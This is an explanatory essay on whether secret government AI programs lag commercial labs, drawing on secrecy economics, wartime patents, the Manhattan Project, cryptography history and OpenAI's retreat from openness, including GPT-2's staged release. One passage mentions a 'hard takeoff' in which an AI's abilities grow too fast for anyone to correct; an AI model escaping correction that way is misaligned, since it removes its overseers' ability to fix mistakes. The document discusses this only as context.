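# Growing secrecy at commercial AI labs and the argument that closed state programs lag

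## Why closed state programs are expected to lag

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems known to the public and are called frontier labs. The models they train are very large networks of numbers, which computers adjust over weeks or months until the networks can write text, produce software or work through mathematics. Governments also do AI research and classify some of it, which makes it a crime for the people who work on it to disclose it. A state program is classified AI research done by government staff or contractors.

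Many people who work on AI think a state program could not have better AI than the companies, though outsiders have no direct way to check. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, might have trained a model at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, that outperforms anything OpenAI or Anthropic has. The idea is not absurd, given that tens of thousands of people work at the compound and some of the best tools there have long been highly classified (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*).

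People who expect closed state programs to lag point partly to the agencies' own behavior. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said of the commercial market that "we want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency was already trying out Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026, first published in the New York Times). In a joint test, Mythos had also found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, according to an unnamed official, who added that finding a weakness that fast does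 not mean exploiting it that fast (Finley, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). An agency with an equally good tool of its own would presumably have already used it on those systems.

The Defense Department also buys from the companies. CDAO, its office for digital technology and AI, describes a "commercial-first approach" to adopting AI. Early in 2026 the department fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. A secret in-house model would have been useful then, but the department looked for several other large language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By August officials were telling reporters that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Anthropic's Claude had switched to other frontier models, The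 Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

None of this proves that closed state programs lag. An agency with a very secret model would not share it across the Pentagon, and it would have reasons to keep using the companies' products, including cover. The NSA's attachment to Mythos is harder to explain that way, since probing networks for flaws is one of its main jobs.

### The openness argument

Many people also think that secrecy slows research down, which would count against a secret program even if nobody knew what the agencies buy. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a company event in 2023 that whoever does AI research in secret falls behind, Verdict reported. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he answers a question about defense and geopolitics with "The more secretive you become, the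 more you slow yourself down."

Applied to governments, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research moves faster when the organization doing it is open.
2. The frontier labs are open.
3. State programs are closed.
4. So state programs lag behind the frontier labs.

The gain in the first premise is the openness advantage, which is the research speed an organization gets from reading, publishing and discussing work freely. The conclusion follows only if this advantage is large, because a government could make up for a small one with money or people.

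### Reading, telling and talking

An organization can be open in three ways. It can read outsiders' findings, share its own findings with outsiders, and let its staff share information with one another. It can do any one of these without the others.

A team of twenty might lose a week of expensive computing each time its model's error rate jumps during training instead of falling steadily. If someone on the team finds a paper by a university group that traced the same problem to a single setting, an afternoon of reading could replace a month of trial and error. In the best-known real case, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017, which set out the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Semafor gives it as an example of how knowledge that company researchers gained with Big Tech's resources still reached academics. LeCun recalls that the paper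 had about seven hundred citations before its authors had presented it at a conference.

The benefits of publishing come more slowly. Suppose the team publishes its own fix, and a student elsewhere replies that it only seems to work because of a mistake in the team's test. LeCun stresses the value of this kind of correction. He says ideas that rise through a company's hierarchy can look amazing when nobody has challenged them, and that peer review, however brutal, can stop researchers from fooling themselves. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also lists outsiders' discovery of bugs and security faults among the benefits of openness. Publishing helps with hiring too. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since papers build a reputation, and that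 this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers.

Researchers also learn from informal conversations with colleagues in the same building. Over lunch, one might learn that another had already hit the same fault on a different model, but only if both are allowed to say what they are working on.

Reading and internal discussion speed up the organization that does them, while telling outsiders speeds up everyone who reads, including competitors. In return, the organization that shares gets only corrections, recruits and whatever improvements others choose to share. Much of the case for the first premise concerns the field as a whole. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), for instance, supports openness because it helps researchers build on one another's work, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) does so because it lets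 skilled people test ideas quickly and improve on existing models. Both points can be true even if any single lab would do best to read everything and publish nothing.

Bostrom analyzed the economics of openness and was unsure whether it would speed up even the field as a whole. A rule that forced every developer to be open could speed progress, but it could also slow it, because firms that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in developing them. He thought it plausible that a single developer choosing to be more open would speed progress, especially in theoretical work. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that releasing models does more to help people build them into products than to advance the frontier, because few outsiders have the talent, data and computing power for frontier research.

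LeCun's strongest claim is that a problem someone solves in secret was probably not that difficult. This is nearly impossible to test, since any secret success then counts as evidence that the problem was easy. A recent case fits the claim poorly. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that they were making faster-than-expected progress on mathematics that could help unlock encryption, and according to VandeHei this stayed secret for months. But the companies' researchers started from decades of published mathematics, and secret work that builds on open work is much easier to do well than secret work from nothing.

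### What a closed program can still read

A secret program can do the same. It stops publishing and usually loses some informal discussion with outside researchers, but it can still read what others publish. An NSA mathematician can download a paper on the day it appears. An agency can also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, on a classified computer and report the results to nobody. A former Defense Department official asserts in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that Chinese researchers have turned American open-source AI to military use this way. By this reasoning, a closed program should be ahead, since it knows everything public as well as its own discoveries.

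A closed program can read published research, but Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator has a head start even after publishing it. Firms do original research partly to build what economists call absorptive capacity, the skill that lets them keep up with the state of the art. A program that only read other people's research would soon struggle to understand it. LeCun says that work close to a finished product also depends on know-how and details specific to one lab's infrastructure, which a classical paper could not convey. Much of that knowledge moves with people, and Bostrom considers the movement of staff and interns between organizations an important way for ideas to spread. Someone in a classified program cannot easily ask a paper's author a question, because the question itself would reveal what the program is doing.

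So a closed program that keeps up with published research should trail only by the time it takes to absorb other people's work, as long as others keep publishing. If everyone stopped, every developer would have to make every discovery in-house. Bostrom argues that a group's odds of winning would then rise faster than in proportion to its size, while under open development they might rise roughly in proportion. A rich government might therefore prefer that no one publish.

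### What a lab can disclose or withhold

Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which can vary by degree. For a frontier lab, the main dimensions are the six parts of making a model.

| Item | What it is | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network: its size, its layers and how they connect | Build a network of the same shape, still untrained |
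| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learns from, and the rules for choosing and mixing it | Assemble a similar collection, or check it for private or copyrighted material |
| Training compute | The number of calculations used to train the model | Estimate the cost and judge how much of the result came from sheer scale |
| Training method | The recipe: the order of the stages, the settings, the remedies for failed runs | Skip months of trial and error |
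| Code | The programs that carry out the training and run the model | Repeat and extend the work, given enough machines |
| Weights | The numbers that the finished model consists of | Run the model at once and modify it |

A lab can release a model's weights, architecture or training method and keep the rest secret. People who have the weights can use the model without learning how the lab made it, and those who know the architecture and method may still lack the money to train a model. A Future of Life Institute post distinguishes technical information (papers, data, source code) from strategic information, such as goals and timelines, and recommends deciding separately how open to be about each. The argument that closed state programs lag is mostly about technical information.

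Companies and governments keep secrets under different rules. A trade secret is business information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company can publish its own trade secrets whenever its managers see an advantage in doing so. It protects them mainly through contracts and lawsuits, although theft can also be a crime, and it has no claim against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. Classified information is information that officials have formally restricted because its disclosure could harm national security. To see it, a person needs a security clearance and a reason to know that particular thing, and a person who leaks it faces prosecution. Neither a state program nor the scientist who made a classified discovery can publish it until officials declassify it.

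### External and internal secrecy

Trade secrecy and classification both keep information from outsiders. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, call this external secrecy and distinguish it from internal secrecy, where people withhold information from their own colleagues, overseers or even superiors. Security agencies adopt internal secrecy to maintain external secrecy, because a foreign spy who gets hired or an employee who decides to leak can then take only the information their own job gives them access to.

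State programs usually protect secrets through compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information their own work requires. In Fortune (2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who has no need to read covert sources' reports on Chinese military technology. This is good security, but it also prevents the lunchtime conversations that could save a training run.

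Scholars broadly agree that organizations innovate more when their staff share ideas freely. Joseph and Poznansky try to explain why secretive security agencies, which discourage sharing, have still produced radical inventions such as the reconnaissance satellite. In their model, a researcher has an idea that is risky and politically awkward. At an open agency, the manager would have to approve even a pilot study and would be blamed if it went wrong, so the manager refuses. At a secret agency, the researcher can run the pilot quietly, at greater personal sacrifice, and bring the idea to the manager once there is evidence that it works. The manager prefers not to ask about such pilots, even when checking would take no effort, because not knowing partly excuses the manager if one goes wrong.

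This objection to the first premise is valid but limited in scope. The model compares open and secret public agencies, and the effect it describes depends on managers fearing political blame. Joseph and Poznansky point out that private firms encourage the risky spending that public bodies treat as waste, so a frontier lab has less need of secrecy to get a wild idea past a manager. The effect also applies mainly at the start of a project. Later, they write, even secretive agencies may share information widely among cleared staff to refine what they have.

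### The premise about the companies

State programs could lag even if openness made no difference to speed, because they may have less computing power, pay less, hire from a smaller pool and buy slowly. When the US government briefly barred foreign citizens from Mythos in June 2026, the ban covered some of the engineers who had developed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Scientific American reported that no AI company met the Pentagon's requirements for classified use until late 2024.

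The openness argument assumes that the frontier labs are open. There was little doubt of this when Bostrom wrote in 2017. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, and OpenAI had put openness into its name. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that corporate labs now increasingly keep systems internal that are well ahead of anything the public can use. It gives the example of an OpenAI model with gold-medal skill at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which the company would not release for months. A lab that keeps its best work secret gives up part of the advantage that openness is supposed to bring, so the less open the frontier labs are, the less reason there is to expect state programs to lag because they are closed.

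## What earlier secret research shows, 1940 to 1997

Enough secret government research from earlier decades is now public to test whether openness makes research faster, although historians can study only what agencies declassified or failed to keep secret. The evidence that secrecy slows a whole field is much stronger than the evidence that it slows the organization keeping the secret.

### The Manhattan Project

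The United States built the first atomic bombs under General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who strictly compartmentalized the work. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Nobody could travel between the project's sites without Groves's permission.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, was a partial exception. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules that its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had settled by June 1943. Anyone could read a document that would help them work more effectively. The lab did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before speaking, and it held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that the colloquium let people discuss too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for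 morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering at two other sites, although Los Alamos badly needed that information.

Los Alamos combined strict external secrecy with fairly loose internal secrecy. Staff talked with one another behind a fence nine and a half feet high, and censors read their mail.

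Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wanted the same arrangement everywhere. He supported some secrecy, and in 1939 he urged other physicists to delay publishing the measurements that made a bomb look possible. That effort largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to cooperate. But Szilard opposed compartmentalization at the project's Chicago laboratory. After the war he told Congress that without it, the project would have realized about eighteen months earlier that it could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

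Szilard was not a neutral witness. Groves disliked him from the start and, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. Szilard's estimate also can't be checked, because nobody can rerun the project without compartments. But Oppenheimer, who was responsible for results, also thought the exchanges were essential for solving hard problems.

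Despite the project's compartments, the Los Alamos scientists designed and manufactured the weapon essentially from scratch in less than three years (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). It is a clear case of a closed state program leading the world, though it began from published physics and employed many of the best physicists alive. The relative freedom inside the lab also weakened security. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked there without knowing of each other's spying, both gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design.

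### Patents that the government kept secret

Wartime patents are a better test of what secrecy does on average than one famous project, because officials imposed secrecy on thousands of inventions and then lifted it from nearly all of them at once. Gross (2022) studied this episode in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could suspend a patent and order the inventor to keep the application secret. Inventors who broke an order risked two years in prison. By the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, on about one application in 25, covering radar, synthetic rubber and other technologies. A general order ended almost all of them on November 30, 1945.

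An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for a few months. Gross used that difference to estimate the effects of longer secrecy, comparing each secret patent with others of the same type and year. Gross also used a second comparison group of 13,131 patents that officials had considered making secret but did not. The analysis excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after the war.

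Inventions kept secret for longer led to fewer later inventions. Among firms that had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after adjusting for the usual pattern in each field. The difference came from patents that other people filed three or four years afterwards, and it then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work, though the inventions were not permanently forgotten. Firms cited their own secret patents as often as before, so the loss fell on outsiders.

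Secrecy also pushed firms out of the affected fields. Firms were more likely to stop patenting in a field if officials had ordered a larger share of their wartime patent applications there kept secret, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without a government contract. Some firms may have kept inventing without filing patents, but Gross doubts that this explains the result, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

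Gross tested whether secrecy kept products off the market by searching the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as the terms from ordinary patents.

The secrecy orders kept most secrets. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents appeared in books and other patents no more often than other new words did. Their use jumped that year. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

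The most relevant result for state programs is that Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations of inventions by the government's own research contractors. These contractors had a customer and could ask permission to share their work with other trusted firms. Much of the damage elsewhere came from firms that could neither sell an invention nor prevent others from copying it, and a government laboratory does not depend on sales. The study is good evidence that secrecy slows a field but weak evidence that it slows the people who hold the secrets.

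Companies also keep secrets by choice, and the law affects how often they do. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) used the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that US states adopted at different times from 1981 onward and that usually strengthened firms' legal protection against theft of their secrets. The paper compared patenting before and after each state's protection changed, using 1.45 million patents whose US inventors and owners were all in one state. It separated patents on products from patents on processes, meaning ways of making or doing something, because rivals can buy a product and take it apart, but a process inside a factory is hard to see.

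On a scale of legal protection from zero to one, a full-point increase was associated with about 12% fewer process patents and only about 1% fewer product patents in the same technology class. The average state's score rose by 0.42 points, so the typical effect was less than half as large. The effect was concentrated among individuals and small firms, and in fields such as chemicals where one patent can cover a whole invention. It was close to zero in complex technologies such as semiconductors.

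A lab's training method is a process in this sense and is well suited to secrecy, because a customer can use the finished model without seeing how the lab made it. Ganglmair and Reimers could only simulate how secrecy affects progress, because nobody can count inventions that stay secret. In their simulations, stronger secrecy leaves others less to build on, but it can also encourage firms to invest in the original invention. The second effect can outweigh the first in industries with little follow-on work.

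### Ideas that people test only in secret

Joseph and Poznansky's model of quiet pilot studies covers ideas that might never become inventions, whereas the patent studies start with inventions that already exist. In the model, a researcher and a manager want the same thing for the country and fear the same scandals. Testing an idea and deploying it each do political damage. Whoever authorizes a step suffers all of its damage, and the other person suffers only a fraction.

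Suppose an idea has an even chance of bringing a benefit of 10 or doing damage of 5. Testing it costs 3 and deploying it costs 6, and the person who did not authorize a step bears a quarter of its cost. At an open agency, the decision goes as follows:

1. The manager will not deploy the idea untested, because the average benefit is only 2.5 and the cost is 6.
2. The manager will not approve a test either. It costs 3, and half the time it leads to a deployment worth 10 minus 6. The expected gain is 2, so the manager expects to lose 1.
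3. The researcher needs approval even for a test, and the idea dies.

At a secret agency, the researcher can run the test without asking permission. The test costs the researcher 3, but if it succeeds, the manager will authorize deployment and bear most of the deployment cost. The researcher then pays only 1.5 more for a benefit of 10. Before the test, this prospect is worth 4.25 on average, so the researcher's expected profit is 1.25. The manager also expects to gain 1.25, because the researcher chose to run the test and the manager bears only a quarter of its cost. If the manager asks about the project, the manager loses that gain and must either take full responsibility or shut the project down.

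Let *k* be the cost of the test, *c* the cost of deployment, *b* the expected benefit when a test succeeds, *p* the chance of success, and *x* the fraction of *c* that falls on the person who did not decide. If both people face the same costs, the manager refuses an open test when *p*(*b* − *c*) is less than *k*, and the researcher runs a secret one when *p*(*b* − *xc*) is greater than *k*. Since *x* is less than one, some ideas satisfy both conditions, and these are tested only in secret.

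Joseph and Poznansky predict that secrecy helps projects that carry little political risk but are so new that nobody can say whether they will work. They also expect it to help projects that look very valuable but require research that would ruin a manager who approved it. They expect no benefit from secrecy when the research is uncontroversial and everyone already thinks the idea will succeed, because a manager will approve that work openly.

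CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, is their example of deep uncertainty. It began in the Air Force, where it was classified but colleagues and Congress could follow it. The Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, ruled that nobody could build even a mockup without his approval, and he refused to fund serious development. No one had yet put a satellite in orbit, and the administration wanted to cut spending. Officers on the project then proposed that the Air Force pretend to cancel the satellite while the CIA, whose director could spend money without producing receipts, secretly restarted it.

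This is a neat comparison of two agencies handling the same idea, but Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge a flaw. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before the CIA's version got going, and that changed American minds about satellites. The Air Force's refusal is well documented, but it is much less clear whether secrecy would have saved the satellite without Sputnik. Both versions were also closed to the public, so the case can only be used to compare degrees of internal secrecy, not classified work with published work.

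MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, is the high-stakes case. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb $300,000 free of the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's team dosed people with LSD without their knowledge. When Frank Olson, an Army employee, died after one such experiment, Dulles criticized Gottlieb in a letter but let the experiments continue. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. The model predicts many failures like this, since secrecy allows people to test ideas that look bad from the start. An outside reviewer would rightly have stopped the experiments much sooner.

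### How long secrets keep

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. The task force, whose members included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, advised officials not to count on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. It expected rivals to learn the information through spies, leaks or their own research.

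The task force thought that secrecy also slowed American work. It argued that the US lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released its wartime results in 1946, and that nuclear reactor research sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. It doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. These are judgments by experienced people without a comparison group, and all three fields were also attracting money for other reasons. The task force wanted most research to be open and thought the volume of classified technical information could shrink by perhaps 90%. It would have kept secrecy mainly for detailed designs and manufacturing techniques, much as a company does.

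It also complained that special access rules, which limit a project to a short list of people, kept out competent outsiders who might have contributed, and that the classified laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant scientists. One member predicted that within a decade American weapons research would be little better than mediocre.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War, thought the claim that no secret keeps for long was plainly false. According to the FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, his example was a method of detecting submarines with pulses. The United States had developed it over years and was still the only country that had it when the war came.

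### Cryptography

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, fits Bush's view better than the task force's. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Anyone can encode a message with a key the recipient has published, but decoding it takes a second key that the recipient keeps private.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, were the first to work out public-key cryptography. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Academics in the United States published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and GCHQ did not disclose its own work until 1997.

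The other case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and studying how the difference affects the output. IBM researchers and the NSA both knew the technique by 1974, when IBM was designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The IBM researchers strengthened the cipher against the technique and, as the NSA wanted, did not reveal why. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990.

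| Idea | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Lead | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | GCHQ (Ellis), 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ (Cocks), 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| The method now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange | GCHQ (Williamson), 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
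| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | at least 16 years | 1994 |

The leads in public-key cryptography were close to the five years the task force guessed. Differential cryptanalysis, a vital secret, stayed hidden more than three times as long. The closed side was first in both cases, despite its secrecy.

Being first with public-key cryptography was worth much less, however. GCHQ saw little practical use for the idea on the computers of the time. After the academics published, others attacked the methods, improved them and built them into products, and they became the basis of secure commerce on the internet. This resembles the generation of follow-on work that Gross describes as missing. Being first with differential cryptanalysis was worth more because the IBM team needed it for only one purpose, designing a cipher that resisted the attack.

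Secret agencies also had an unusual advantage in these years, because governments employed most of the world's serious cryptographers and few academics worked on the subject before the mid-1970s. A closed organization can more easily do without outsiders' ideas when few outsiders work in the field. The cases are also a biased sample, because agencies have had good reason to disclose discoveries that make them look clever and no duty to list the ones that academics made first.

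### Research that needs vast computing power

None of the cryptographic discoveries required much equipment, and Cocks said his took him about half an hour. A closed program can match the rest of the world at this kind of work by hiring a few gifted people. Training a frontier AI model, however, takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and researchers learn which ideas work largely by running experiments on those chips.

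That makes the Manhattan Project the closer comparison. It cost about $2 billion, of which Los Alamos received only about 4%. Most of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, that produced uranium and plutonium. The compartments may well have wasted time and money, but the government could absorb the waste because it was spending far more than anyone else could. A state program might lead in AI for the same reason, but only if it had many more chips than any company.

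Internal secrecy also does more harm when experiments are expensive, because a team that repeats a failed training run wastes much more than a mathematician who repeats a colleague's mistake. Compartments should therefore do more damage in AI than they did in cryptography, including at the AI companies that have begun to use them. Joseph and Poznansky's mechanism would help less, because it is much easier for a researcher to give a few people a drug without telling the director than to use ten thousand chips unnoticed.

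Secrets are also harder to keep in larger projects. FAS's guide to classification estimates that the chance of a secret reaching an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know it, and that the chance of a leak through careless conversation between colleagues rises faster than that. Only a handful of people needed to know what Cocks had found, while a large training run involves engineers, chip suppliers and a power company. Most of them, however, would not need to know the details of the method.

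An algorithmic insight, a technique that makes models better or cheaper to train, could be as short as Cocks's idea, and a classified team might keep one to itself in the same way. But the secret would probably not last as long. The task force observed that a reasonably sophisticated group can often rediscover a technical secret once it decides the effort is worthwhile. Few people outside government were looking for differential cryptanalysis in 1974, while several rich companies are now looking for better ways to train AI, so a secret training technique would more likely last a year or two than sixteen years.

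## Open publication and its first limits, 2015 to 2022

In 2015, a company that found a better way to train AI usually published it, so its rivals did not have to rediscover it. By 2022, companies still published most of their methods in detail, but they had begun to withhold trained models, code and data.

### Why companies published

Labs probably published their work mainly to attract researchers. Bostrom noted that researchers prefer employers who let them publish. They also gain more credit for results that others can check, so a lab that wanted to hire them had to publish the details as well as the main results.

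Some companies published work that could help sell their products. Nvidia released the code for training its Megatron language model but not the trained model, and anyone who used the code was likely to need Nvidia's chips. In advice to the US government on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) listed among firms' reasons for releasing them brand, recruiting and the hope that outside developers would improve the company's technology.

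Competition for staff can explain why companies published their own research, since a lab that stopped would have lost researchers to labs that hadn't. The benefits of reading rivals' papers can't explain it, because a company could read them without publishing anything itself. The pressure to publish would weaken if researchers came to care more about pay or computing power, or if all the labs stopped publishing at about the same time.

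### The transformer paper

Google's transformer paper shows how much a company would give away. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wanted to improve machine translation. Most earlier systems processed a sentence one word at a time, and because each step had to wait for the previous one, it was hard to spread the work over many chips. The transformer processes all the words at once. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The operation fits on one line:

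Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of numbers that the network computes from the words. Multiplying *Q* by *K* gives a relevance score for each pair of words. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and these determine how much of each word's row in *V* goes into the result. Before applying softmax, the network divides the scores by the square root of *d*, the length of a row in *K*, a detail that a lab could easily have kept to itself. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, large scores would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from.

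Besides the formula for attention, "Attention Is All You Need" gave the size and number of the layers, the public collections of translated sentences used for training, and the rule for changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the network. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. The paper estimated the model's training compute at about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations by multiplying 302,400 seconds by 8 chips and by 9.5 trillion calculations per second per chip. It also reported which variations had made the model worse and which had made almost no difference, so readers could skip those experiments. The paper linked to the code but did not include the trained weights, though a university group with eight such chips could have trained its own in less than a week.

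Google had also drawn on open work to build the transformer. Adam, the algorithm used to train it, came from academics, and the shortcuts that carry information past each layer came from a Microsoft team. OpenAI then built its GPT models, which generate text, on the transformer.

### Which companies supplied the ideas

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, measured how widely companies' published techniques spread. They studied the ten language models with the most training compute among those their developers had publicly documented by June 2023. The models came from American companies, Google's sister lab DeepMind in London, and Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China. Cottier and colleagues compiled a list of techniques from a survey of the field, traced each to the earliest paper they could find, and counted how many of the ten models used it. Companies had contributed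 to 26 of these techniques.

| Company | Techniques it introduced | Times the ten models used them |
|---|---|---|
| Google, excluding DeepMind | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

Cottier and colleagues warn that their choice of techniques was somewhat arbitrary. Meta would have ranked above OpenAI if they had left out one OpenAI technique, showing a model a few worked examples in its instructions. Google's lead is too large for such a change to matter. A bigger limitation is that the study could count only what companies disclosed. It left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about them, and a company that kept an important technique secret got no credit for it.

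Google published the most papers but did not stay ahead. Its labs had the largest known training runs for much of the 2010s, but by 2023 OpenAI held the record. The study's database contains 163 OpenAI papers, which averaged 125 citations each, and more than 10,000 Google papers, which averaged 43. Google's openness clearly benefited its competitors, but this comparison can't show how much OpenAI owed to Google's papers, because Microsoft's money also helped OpenAI catch up.

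### What OpenAI said about openness

OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit with $1 billion committed by its backers. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. It presented itself as an alternative to corporate research, which, according to Fortune (2015), often appeared in papers but ultimately served commercial interests. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported that the announcement came during the field's biggest technical conference, when many potential hires were in one place.

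Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, one of its founders privately described openness as temporary. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, to argue that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Hassabis linked to a blog post about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

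Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered the blog post in an email to Musk, reprinted from court documents in the Internal Tech Emails newsletter issue *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Sutskever argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

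OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a public response to a lawsuit by Musk, but ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. VentureBeat printed the full sentence. The omitted remark supports the view that labs published largely to attract staff. It is only one person's email, but that person ran the research, and the two other founders copied on it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later led the company.

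OpenAI's public language about openness had changed by 2018. In its 2016 tax filing, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The 2018 filing no longer contained that line, according to a comparison of the filings in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026). In testimony to Congress on April 18, 2018, OpenAI's Jack Clark described the company's Charter as recently published and included its text (Clark, 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

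The Charter gives no commercial reason for publishing less. But OpenAI later said that it had concluded in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and that its leaders were discussing a for-profit company by the end of that year.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI first acted on that forecast on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had about 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights, and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

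OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. It cited the Charter, called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give people more time to discuss the consequences. Its announcement described how it had chosen the web pages in the dataset, by following links from Reddit posts with at least three points. Others could therefore assemble a similar collection.

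In May it began calling its approach a staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

In May OpenAI also gave selected partners in AI and security the two larger versions of GPT-2, and it published part of the training data and samples of the model's output to help researchers detect machine-written text. In June it testified to Congress about synthetic media. In August it reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. In October, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, Google published T5, a language model about seven times as large with 11 billion parameters, and released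 its weights, code and data.

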